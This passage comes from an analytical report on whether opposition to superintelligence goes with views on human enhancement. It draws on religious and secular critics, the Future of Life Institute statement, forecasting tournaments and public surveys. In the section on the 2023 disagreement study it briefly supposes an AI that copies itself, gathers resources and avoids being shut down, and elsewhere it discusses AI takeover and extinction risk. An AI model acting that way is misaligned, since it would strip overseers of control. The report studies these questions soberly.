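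Other Catholic texts combine the same concerns. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, treats intelligence as part of how God made people in his own image. According to Christian Today's *Vatican sees dangers in AI* (2025), the note repeats Francis's warning that weapons which choose their own targets pose an "existential risk", and his call to ban them. CAPP-USA's Catholic commentary, also titled *Antiqua et Nova*, instead emphasises the danger that people will make an idol of AI.

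Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, in May 2026 and devoted it to AI. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* finds that it clearly rejects transhumanist aims. The Church has nevertheless stayed in contact with the AI industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) reports that Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, attended the encyclical's presentation at the Vatican.

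### The charge of eugenics

Secular critics have made a similar connection between AI and enhancement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, whose case against settling space is described above, argue that one family of ideas, which they call TESCREAL, is behind the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that technology will soon transform life abruptly), cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (the movement for better reasoning that formed around Yudkowsky), effective altruism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions).

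Gebru and Torres consider AGI an odd goal for an industry. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, asks how it came to dominate the field and notes that Sam Altman had put the cost at seven trillion dollars. Gebru and Torres trace this goal to an ideal of improved humanity that goes back to twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They think the eugenicists' racism, contempt for disabled people and other prejudices are still widespread in the movement to build AGI. As a result, they argue, the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while the people in charge talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid being held accountable.

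On this view, safety advocates and accelerationists share a programme and disagree about how to carry it out. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for.

The history alone can't show that today's transhumanists share the eugenicists' prejudices. Eugenicists persuaded governments to sterilise people against their will, whereas Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen want parents to choose freely. But parents who choose freely can still act on a belief that some kinds of people are worth less than others, which is what the Catholic theologians worry about when they write of people who come to seem superfluous. The most important evidence is therefore what transhumanists say and do now. According to a summary of the paper by Globaia, not everyone linked to these movements accepts all their ideas, and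 many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them.

Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, questions whether the TESCREAL label is informative. It gives some idea of what a person thinks about living longer or settling other planets, but it is much less useful for predicting their view of AI policy, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants superintelligence stopped, and people who want it as soon as possible. If the members of a group largely agree about enhancement and disagree about AI, the two views can hardly correlate within that group.

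Gebru's concerns also show why "fear of AI" is too broad a description. The paper she wrote with Torres discusses harms such as discrimination and concentrated power, which don't require superintelligence and would not kill everyone. Someone who cares mainly about these harms may want strict limits on AI companies but consider talk of extinction a distraction.

### Torres against Yudkowsky and Soares

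In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that companies should stop trying to build one. But Torres accuses the two men of hiding what they want, and says the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, really means that everyone will die if someone builds it soon. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute wrote in a footnote to a 2024 report that "failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday would be tragic".

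Torres is right that Yudkowsky and Soares don't want the halt to last forever, which a reader of the book could easily miss. But Torres's claim that they want superintelligence "as quickly as possible" is misleading. In the same footnote, the institute said that humanity should build such systems only after learning how to do so safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares think could take decades.

Torres's more serious accusation is that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* if something better took its place. Torres distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which the human species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres argues that Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent only the second. Torres calls this "digital eugenics" because it aims to replace the species, whereas earlier eugenicists wanted to improve it.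 If Yudkowsky and Soares have this aim, Torres says, humanity dies out whether or not anyone learns to control superintelligence.

Yudkowsky told one interviewer that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get godlike minds that were happy and cared about each other. Rosenberg quotes the same remark in his religious criticism. Both the interviewer and Rosenberg also report that Yudkowsky said nobody actually faces this choice, and Rosenberg adds Yudkowsky's explanation that "worthy successors" would not kill us. His answer to an extreme hypothetical is weak evidence of a plan, but it does show that he doesn't value the human species above everything else.

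In another interview, while describing a future in which people might live as software, Yudkowsky imagined clearing all the humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. Torres takes this as a wish to eliminate people, but Yudkowsky had just said he could see a case for letting existing people keep their unimproved brains. But he also wondered whether having an ordinary child would still be ethical once parents could have a transhuman one, and he compared the ordinary child to a "crippled" one. This comparison supports Torres's charge better than the park remark does, because it implies that children like today's would be a mistake.

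Torres also says nobody could ever control a superintelligence, and borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that guaranteeing the safety of a system that keeps rewriting itself is like building a perpetual motion machine. Physicists can explain why perpetual motion is impossible, but nobody has an equally firm proof about AI. Torres concludes that a ban should be permanent, and would rather spend the money on restoring ecosystems, ending poverty and providing free health care. For now, though, Torres wants the companies to stop, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

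### One statement with many kinds of signatory

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which many of these opponents backed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Bannon was among them. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō gathered. The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject.

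The signatories' views on other technologies have little in common. Soares and Mowshowitz both signed. Soares wants to use genetic engineering to make people more intelligent, and Mowshowitz wants nearly everything except superintelligence to go faster. The Future of Life Institute also lists the musician Grimes alongside Bannon. Allen had gone on Bannon's show to attack what Salvo's *The Theocracy of Machines* describes as the "Dark Transhumanist vision of Musk and Grimes", a future in which people would have to submit to machines.

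They don't agree about superintelligence. Hardin (2026) collected some of their reasons in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the institute. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described what scientists must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he presumably hopes they will reach it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". Proof that they were safe would not remove his moral objection. But he also wanted companies to develop AI tools quickly to cure diseases, so even he was not hostile to AI in general.

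The institute made this possible by asking for very little and offering many reasons for it. Its preamble mentions human extinction, but also lost jobs, national security and threats to liberty and dignity, and a signatory needs to accept only one of these. The institute also welcomes "innovative AI tools" in the preamble, which reassures people who like technology. Mowshowitz writes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Soares would have written a different statement, but signed because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences.

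The policy's vagueness is a drawback. The policy writer Dean Ball complained that any detailed version would be much less pleasant to sign, because only a global body with dangerous powers could enforce it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". His comparison works for a declaration of principle, but it doesn't help decide who should judge whether a superintelligence is safe, and the signatories would probably disagree about that.

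Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had opposed superintelligence forever, because he objected to the condition that somebody must first show it to be safe. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement. Kokotajlo supposed the condition was there to win over people like Ball. The condition matters to Soares and Bengio too, because without it they would be asking humanity to give up a technology they hope will eventually do enormous good.

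### Where the coalition could divide

The demand for public consent could become awkward for the transhumanists. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had both scientific consensus and strong public support before people developed it. Religious signatories could demand the same two conditions before anyone edits a human embryo, and Soares would have to explain why the public should have a veto over superintelligence but not over enhancement. He could answer that a failed superintelligence might kill everyone, while a failed edit would not. Moore or Bannon could reply that other kinds of harm also call for public consent.

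The Future of Life Institute's 2026 campaigns have used language that suits the religious critics better than it suits Yudkowsky. According to Hardin, the institute launched an advertising and lobbying effort called Protect What's Human in February. In March it published a set of "pro-human" principles with conservative and progressive groups, presenting them as an alternative to a future in which companies replace people in more and more roles. Allen could raise the same concern about enhancement. Yudkowsky, who according to Rosenberg hopes "to be a posthuman someday", might think "pro-human" describes his politics poorly. The institute also promised AI that "amplifies human potential", which transhumanists and religious critics could both support while meaning different things by it.

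The coalition can survive these differences while no government has agreed to a prohibition. They would matter much more if a government did agree, because the members would then have to decide when to lift it. Soares would want to use the period of prohibition to make people more intelligent, which many of his allies would see as another reason for a ban.

### How the mix of opponents changes the correlation

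People oppose superintelligence for such different reasons that the correlation between opposing it and views on enhancement depends heavily on which opponents a researcher counts. Suppose a researcher compares 100 opponents of superintelligence with 100 other people, 60 of whom favour enhancement. Among the opponents, suppose 80% of those from AI safety circles favour enhancement, but only 10% of the religious and secular critics do. The table shows the correlation as phi, the measure of association introduced earlier.

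| Opponents from AI safety circles (invented figures) | Religious and secular critics | Opponents who favour enhancement | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 66 | +0.06 |
| 50 | 50 | 45 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 80 | 24 | −0.36 |

Opinions within each group are the same in every row, so the correlation changes sign only because the mix of groups changes. With these figures, it is positive only if more than about 71 of the 100 opponents come from AI safety circles. The well-known names on the Statement on Superintelligence are a poor guide to the real mix, because the institute wanted as varied a coalition as possible. The signatories alone also can't show a correlation, because they have all taken the same position on superintelligence. A researcher would need to compare them with people who declined to sign.

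The wording of a question can also change who is counted as fearing AI. If a survey asks whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, Allen might say no, and so might a critic who is mainly worried about discrimination. Safety advocates would then make up a larger share of that group, and fear of AI would appear to go with support for enhancement. If the survey asks instead whether companies should slow down, the other critics would also say yes, and the correlation could turn negative.

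## What do surveys of forecasters and of AI safety circles show?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same group of people to estimate the dangers from AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons. Those who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for the other two, a link within individuals that the 2008 Oxford survey did not show. The link is only between estimates of danger, though, and someone who thinks nuclear war is likely may still want more nuclear power stations. The evidence about which technologies AI safety advocates want more of is much weaker.

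### How the tournament worked

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts, mainly on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts.

In *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Ezra Karger, one of the institute's research directors, about the design. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

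Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers also asked people to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored them on that. The headline figures mostly come from the participants' own opinions, which the organisers did not reward.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. In the rows for AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the subject of that row.

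| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Experts' estimates of extinction risk were about eight times as high as superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times as high for nuclear weapons. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity (4% against 2%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

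Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

### Why the fears might go together

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions about risk were "highly correlated across topics", but gives no coefficients. For example, participants with higher estimates for AI also gave higher estimates, on average, for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. The announcement also reports that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates for every source of risk.

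Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is. Someone who believes that governments cooperate badly and regulators react too late has a reason to worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. He would like to ask forecasters whether the world came close to a nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. If people who fear AI mostly said yes and people who don't mostly said no, their disagreement about AI would partly be a disagreement about how fragile the world is.

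Critics of the tournament worried that the correlation merely reflected a difference between optimists and pessimists. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this might be true, but he thinks it is impossible to tell this explanation apart from the possibility that the risks themselves are connected. He sees the correlation as a finding to explore rather than a flaw.

The risks could be connected through AI, so a single fear can raise two estimates, as with nanotechnology. For example, someone who expects AI to help terrorists design pathogens will give higher figures for both AI and pathogens.

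Another possible cause is that people have little practice with small probabilities. In everyday life hardly anybody has to tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, so some participants may write larger numbers than others. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction, their median answer was 5% when the question used percentages and 1 in 15 million when it used odds, though the two versions also gave different examples. An institute employee who commented on the announcement thought that experts and superforecasters were probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested them in the same way.

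A simple model shows how far such a habit could go. Suppose the logarithm of each estimate is the sum of two parts, a personal habit that affects all of someone's answers and a view about the particular danger. If the habit has variance *H* across people and the views have variance *V*, and if views about different dangers are unrelated, the correlation between two dangers is

*r* = *H*/(*H* + *V*)

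When habits vary as much as views do, the correlation is 0.5, even though people's views of AI are unrelated to their views of nuclear war. When habits vary half as much, it is about 0.33. The formula also holds if *H* measures a belief that the world is fragile, so the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish a conviction from a habit.

Experts and superforecasters agreed about the risk of extinction from asteroids and similar natural dangers, which they could not have done if experts simply inflated every small number. But this compares the two groups, and individuals within each group may still differ in how they use small numbers. People can also estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts, so such habits affect that estimate less. A researcher with the individual answers could check whether people who gave high figures for AI also gave high figures for asteroids.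 If they did, the way they use numbers would be a likelier explanation than their beliefs about technology.

### Whether recruitment explains it

About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can and often worry about extinction. The researchers looked for recruits on the movement's main forum, where a notice titled *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited readers to apply and included initial questions about their views on existential risk. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample of people who were willing to spend months on the project.

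A commenter on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to take part. Three superforecasters told him that they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks.

Recruitment could create a correlation if one group was more worried about every risk than the other. Even if estimates for AI and nuclear weapons were unrelated within each group, pooling the groups would produce a correlation, because experts gave higher figures for both. The strength of that correlation depends on how much people within each group disagree. The figures below use the medians in the table above, assume groups of equal size and compare the logarithms of the estimates.

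| Typical difference from the group's average (assumed) | Correlation caused by pooling alone |
|---|---|
| A factor of 3 | 0.46 |
| A factor of 10 | 0.16 |
| A factor of 30 | 0.08 |

The last row is probably closest to the truth. Among superforecasters who gave an answer above zero, estimates near the top of the range were tens of thousands of times as large as those near the bottom. With so much variation among superforecasters, the gap between them and the experts is unlikely to produce a high correlation by itself.

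Effective altruism could have a larger effect within the groups, because its members read many of the same books. In one of them, *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pathogens and 0.1% for nuclear war. Another commenter noticed that the nuclear experts' figure of 0.55% was more than five times Ord's, even though Ord also counted outcomes other than extinction. So the experts can't all have been copying him. Comparing those who had attended a meetup with those who hadn't would show how much the shared culture matters.

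### What the correlation leaves out

The tournament's nuclear questions were about weapons, and its biological questions were about pathogens, including natural ones. A high estimate of either risk doesn't show what a forecaster thinks of reactors or embryo selection. Of the four technologies this report compares with AI, the main questions covered only genetic engineering, and only its potential to cause a plague.

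An estimate of danger also doesn't show how fast someone wants a technology to develop. The closest the tournament came to measuring this was asking participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters put the chance of it causing extinction below 0.5%. So people can give a low estimate and still think a danger deserves more attention than it gets.

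The participants most worried about AI did not expect much faster progress in the near future than the least worried did. The two groups, each a third of the participants, gave similar answers to most of the short-range questions, such as how much companies would spend on training an AI system. According to Karger, the experts and the superforecasters disagreed only moderately about when advanced AI would arrive, giving median dates of 2046 and 2060 respectively. They disagreed far more about its effects. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%.

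People who think an invention can transform the economy in a few years have reason to expect both larger benefits and larger disasters from it. They may fear AI because they believe technology is powerful rather than because they dislike it.

Results so far don't show which participants have better judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that accuracy on such questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

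Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in the danger from AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried others were. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and done so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. If so, a general outlook would most influence long-range estimates, which are the ones that correlated with one another.

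### Two groups who argued for eight weeks

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for that outlook in a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which it ran in April and May 2023. It chose 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts.

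At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. After eight weeks of reading, writing and talking to each other on video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

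They hadn't simply failed to listen. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours. (The median for the concerned group was 31.)

The researchers also asked whether some event before 2030 might settle the disagreement. One of the best candidates was METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar organisation finding that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap. Sceptics would have raised their estimate roughly tenfold, to 1%, if it had. But in 2023 they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their minds.

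Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics). The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. These outcomes included extinction, a large fall in population and very low wellbeing. A survey limited to this century would therefore count some people as unafraid even though they think AI may well go terribly wrong later.

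Sceptics could give low estimates for this century and still take the risk seriously. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

The institute found that the two groups' differences went beyond AI. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, which made a sudden end to humanity seem unlikely. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many other large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while sceptics wanted to see a dangerous system working.

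The two groups also had different expectations of governments and companies. The concerned participants put the chance that people would develop powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, because of coordinated decisions or the cost, at 4%, while the sceptics put it at 20%. A war between major powers would have made the concerned group considerably more worried about AI, perhaps because they expected rival governments to rush its development.

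Most of these differences would affect views on other inventions too. Somebody who expects abrupt change, trusts theoretical arguments and doubts that people will coordinate should also be more worried than average about engineered plagues and molecular nanotechnology. This fits the tournament's correlation without implying that such people dislike technology. But the study included only 22 people, selected for their extreme disagreement about AI, so it can't show how common this combination of views is.

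### Are safety advocates keener on technology than other people?

Safety advocates accused of Luddism often reply that they like technology more than most people do. In the follow-up, Karger reports that the concerned participants were more confident than the sceptics that people's wellbeing would be high in 2100 if humanity survived powerful AI. They feared AI because they expected extreme results, including very good ones. Someone who thought technology generally made life worse would be unlikely to expect high wellbeing, so the finding gives the advocates' claim some indirect support.

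That is still an opinion about AI, though, and the claim is about technology in general. A direct test would be to ask the same people how dangerous they think AI is and whether they approve of, for example, embryo selection or cryonics, and then report how many gave each combination of answers. If a survey reported only that 60% of respondents feared AI and 60% approved of embryo selection, the share holding both views could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

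Surveys of AI researchers are of little help because they rarely include questions about other technologies. Surveys of alignment researchers would have too few unworried people for comparison, since nearly everyone in that job takes the danger of AI seriously. Surveys would be more useful in communities with more varied opinions, such as the users of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, and the readers of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

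A survey of such readers could also be much larger than the institute's studies. When two opinions are unrelated, their correlation in a random sample of *n* people will usually fall within about 2/√*n* of zero, which is 0.43 for 22 people, 0.15 for 169 and 0.03 for 5,000. With 5,000 answers, a researcher could detect even a weak link between fear of AI and approval of enhancement.

A larger sample would not remove the effects of who joins these communities. Some people join because they worry about AI, and others because they like radical technology. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, half fear AI, half favour enhancement, and the two views are unrelated. One in ten people who hold at least one of these views joins, compared with one in a hundred who hold neither.

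| Members of the community (invented figures) | Favour enhancement | Do not favour it | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear AI | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Do not fear AI | 250 | 25 | 91% |

Among members, fear of AI now goes with much less support for enhancement (phi = −0.41), although there is no link in the population. The members who don't fear AI mostly joined because they like technology. Overall, 65% of members favour enhancement, compared with 50% of the population, but the members who fear AI are no keener on it than the average person. A survey that published only the community's average would seem to confirm the safety advocates' claim, even though it was false of them.

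Personality might also link these views. Some early reviewers of the follow-up suggested that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences than the sceptics. Open-minded people may be readier both to take strange dangers seriously and to welcome strange technologies, so people who fear AI would tend to be enthusiastic about enhancement. A commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested that worried participants might also be more anxious by temperament. In that case, people who fear AI would tend to fear other disasters too, and perhaps be cautious about enhancement. These explanations are still guesses, and the institute listed personality as a subject for further research.

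The evidence so far supports the claim much more strongly for the best-known safety advocates than for everyone who shares their fear of AI. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen have publicly supported enhancement, but other effective altruists disagreed widely about it in their replies to Benson-Tilsen's appeal. A fair test would compare safety advocates with people of similar age, education and occupation, because programmers may like new technology more than most people do, regardless of their views on AI.

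## What do surveys of the general public show?

Robin Hanson's theory that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future predicts that people who worry about AI will also object to technologies such as human genetic engineering. Pollsters have asked Americans about several of these technologies in the same survey, but they mainly publish the total number of people worried about each one, which doesn't show whether the same people worry about more than one. The totals do show that most Americans who worry about AI don't think technology as a whole has been bad for society, which rules out one strong version of the theory.

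### What Pew asked in 2021

*AI and Human Enhancement* (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, 2022) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults. Pew recruited them through random samples of telephone numbers and home addresses, and gave tablets to those without internet access. After refusals and dropouts at each stage, the overall response rate was only 3%. Pew weighted the answers to match the population in age, sex, education and other respects, but people who agree to fill in online surveys may still be more comfortable with technology than those who refuse.

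The survey took place in November 2021, a year before chatbots made AI a common topic. Everyone answered a general question about AI, which Pew described as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, such as recognising speech. Of those surveyed, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 45% felt both equally.

Pew then split the sample at random. 5,153 people answered detailed questions about three uses of AI, and the other 5,107 answered similar questions about three kinds of human enhancement.

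| Widespread use of | Good idea for society | Bad idea | Not sure | Half of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition by police | 46% | 27% | 27% | AI |
| Programs that find false information on social media | 38% | 31% | 30% | AI |
| Driverless cars | 26% | 44% | 29% | AI |
| Robotic exoskeletons for manual workers | 33% | 24% | 42% | Enhancement |
| Gene editing to reduce a baby's risk of serious disease | 30% | 30% | 39% | Enhancement |
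| Brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking | 13% | 56% | 31% | Enhancement |

Driverless cars and brain chips were the two least popular ideas in this survey, but nobody answered questions about both, so it cannot show whether the same people disliked them. Pew Research Center's *5 key themes in Americans’ views about AI and human enhancement*, a short summary of the results, describes wariness about all these developments, which is true of the public as a whole but not necessarily of each person.

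Few people had superintelligence in mind when they said AI concerned them. Pew asked the concerned 37% of adults to give their main reason in their own words. The most common answers were lost jobs (19%), surveillance and hacking (16%) and a loss of human connection (12%). Only 8% of this group, or about 3% of all adults, said AI would become too powerful or outsmart people. Any correlation in these data between views on AI and views on other technologies would therefore mostly reflect everyday worries.

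### What the totals can settle

Pew asked half the sample whether technology had been good or bad for society overall. 48% said its effect had been mostly positive, 41% said equally positive and negative, and 11% said mostly negative. Even if all of that 11% were among the 37% who were concerned about AI, at least 70% of the people concerned about AI did not think technology's effect had been mostly negative.

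Concern about AI could still be correlated with the view that technology is mostly harmful. Pew's totals would fit, for example, if 20% of people concerned about AI held that view, compared with about 6% of everyone else. People concerned about AI would then be more than three times as likely to hold it, and the phi coefficient would be about 0.22, but four in five of them would still not think technology mostly harmful.

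The same method works for human enhancement. Pew asked the whole sample about six possible changes to human abilities, without saying how they would come about. The last column of the table assumes the greatest possible overlap between the two kinds of concern.

| Possible change | Excited | Concerned | Least possible share of people concerned about AI who were not concerned about this |
|---|---|---|---|
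| Preventing serious diseases | 67% | 11% | 70% |
| Processing information much faster | 47% | 23% | 38% |
| Hearing far beyond the normal range | 47% | 24% | 35% |
| Lifting much heavier objects | 44% | 27% | 27% |
| Seeing patterns far beyond normal vision | 41% | 28% | 24% |
| Living decades longer | 41% | 29% | 22% |

More people were excited than concerned about each of these changes, but more were concerned than excited about AI. So on average, the public in 2021 made the same distinction as Yudkowsky and Soares, though for different reasons.

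The totals barely constrain the correlation. All of the 37% who were concerned about AI could be among the 47% who were excited about faster thinking, or none of them could, so phi could be anywhere from −0.72 to +0.81.

Very large majorities can also be misleading, because they guarantee some overlap even between unrelated opinions. In the half of the sample that answered questions about enhancement, 83% wanted brain chips to meet stricter safety standards than today's medical devices, and 80% wanted stricter standards for gene editing than for other medical treatments. At least 63% must have wanted both, but that isn't evidence of a consistent attitude to risky technology, because about 66% would want both if the two opinions were unrelated.

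### Goals and methods

Americans' opinions of enhancement depended heavily on how Pew described it. Nearly half were excited about techniques that would let people process information much faster, but only 13% thought widespread use of brain chips for that purpose would be good for society. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since a person can find an idea exciting and still think it bad for society. Surgery also put people off. 53% said the chips would be more acceptable if people could get them without surgery, and 59% said the same about being able to turn the effects on and off.

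People also cared about what a technology was for. While 77% favoured brain chips that would help paralysed people move, only 25% favoured chips for searching the internet by thought. Some 71% favoured using gene editing to treat a disease a person already has, and 5% favoured using it to make a baby more attractive. Opinions of AI varied in the same way, with 57% excited about AI that could do household chores but only 9% about AI that could make important decisions in people's lives.

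A researcher looking for a link between fear of AI and fear of enhancement could therefore get different results depending on which questions they compare. Someone who dislikes both brain chips and AI that makes life decisions may worry about losing control of their own life. That worry gives them no reason to object to a cure for an inherited disease. Pew did not ask about enhancement as a way to make AI safe, which is the use that Benson-Tilsen and other safety advocates have in mind.

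### Who worries about each technology

If the same kinds of people worry about both AI and enhancement, that is a hint that the worries go together. The table compares some of the groups that Rainie and colleagues reported on.

| Group | More concerned than excited about AI | Driverless cars are a bad idea | Would not want a brain chip | Would not want gene editing for their baby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
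| Men | 34% | 38% | 71% | 44% |
| Women | 40% | 51% | 85% | 54% |
| High school education or less | 41% | 51% | 78% | 55% |
| Postgraduate degree | 29% | 32% | 78% | 41% |
| High religious commitment | Not given | Not given | 88% | 70% |
| Low religious commitment | Not given | Not given | 67% | 35% |

Women were warier than men of AI, driverless cars, gene editing and brain chips. People with less education were warier than people with postgraduate degrees of all of these except brain chips, on which the two groups' views did not differ.

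Even on AI, younger adults aren't consistently more or less worried than older ones. Adults under 30 were less concerned about AI in general than those aged 65 and over (31% against 43%), but they were far more likely to think facial recognition by police was a bad idea (42% against 16%). The second difference may be because young people trust the police less, rather than because of their views on technology.

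Views on enhancement differed most by religious commitment, consistent with the religious objections described earlier. Among people with high religious commitment, 81% said widespread use of brain chips would meddle with nature and cross a line, compared with 50% of those with low commitment. For gene editing, the figures were 72% and 36%. Even for exoskeletons, which can be taken off, they were 48% and 20%. The breakdown of the general AI question covers sex, age, race, education and party but not religion, so it doesn't show whether religious people were also warier of AI.

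Gaps like these produce very little correlation between individuals' views on different technologies, even though they look large in a table. If the differences between men and women in the table were the only link between concern about AI and not wanting a brain chip, the correlation (phi) between those two opinions would be only about 0.01. Even the wide religious gaps over meddling with nature would by themselves produce a phi of only about 0.05 between opinions of brain chips and of gene editing. Most of the variation in these opinions is among people of the same sex or the same level of religious commitment. The real correlations could be much higher, or even negative, without changing the tables of group averages.

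Political party had a more consistent effect, but on views about regulation rather than on worry. For all six applications, most Republicans were more concerned that the government would regulate too much, and most Democrats that it would regulate too little. For driverless cars, 59% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats feared too much regulation, as did 62% and 34% for brain chips. Yet Republicans were also more concerned than Democrats about AI itself (45% against 31%). A survey that asked only about regulation would miss this, and would probably find that views of different technologies go together because of what people think of government.

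### YouGov's sixteen technologies

YouGov's *Emerging Technology* (2023) surveyed 1,000 adult American citizens about 16 technologies in April 2023, after chatbots had become famous. YouGov drew the respondents from a panel of volunteers and matched them to the population. The list does not include nuclear power or nanotechnology, and its closest item to space settlement is "personal space travel", which most people probably take to mean tourism. YouGov asked people for their opinion of a technology only if they had heard of it. The table shows seven of the 16.

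| Technology | Had heard of it | Of these, good for society | Bad for society | Government investment is important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D printing | 87% | 75% | 6% | 68% |
| Artificial organs | 66% | 67% | 13% | 72% |
| Implantable brain-machine interfaces | 39% | 49% | 27% | 60% |
| Gene editing | 58% | 46% | 26% | 62% |
| Personal space travel | 59% | 46% | 22% | 43% |
| AI | 90% | 37% | 33% | 59% |
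| Lab-grown meat | 69% | 35% | 42% | 40% |

As in Pew's survey, AI was less popular than gene editing. But each row covers a different set of people. Nine in ten people had heard of AI, while only half of men and 29% of women had heard of brain-machine interfaces. People who follow such inventions may like technology more than most people do.

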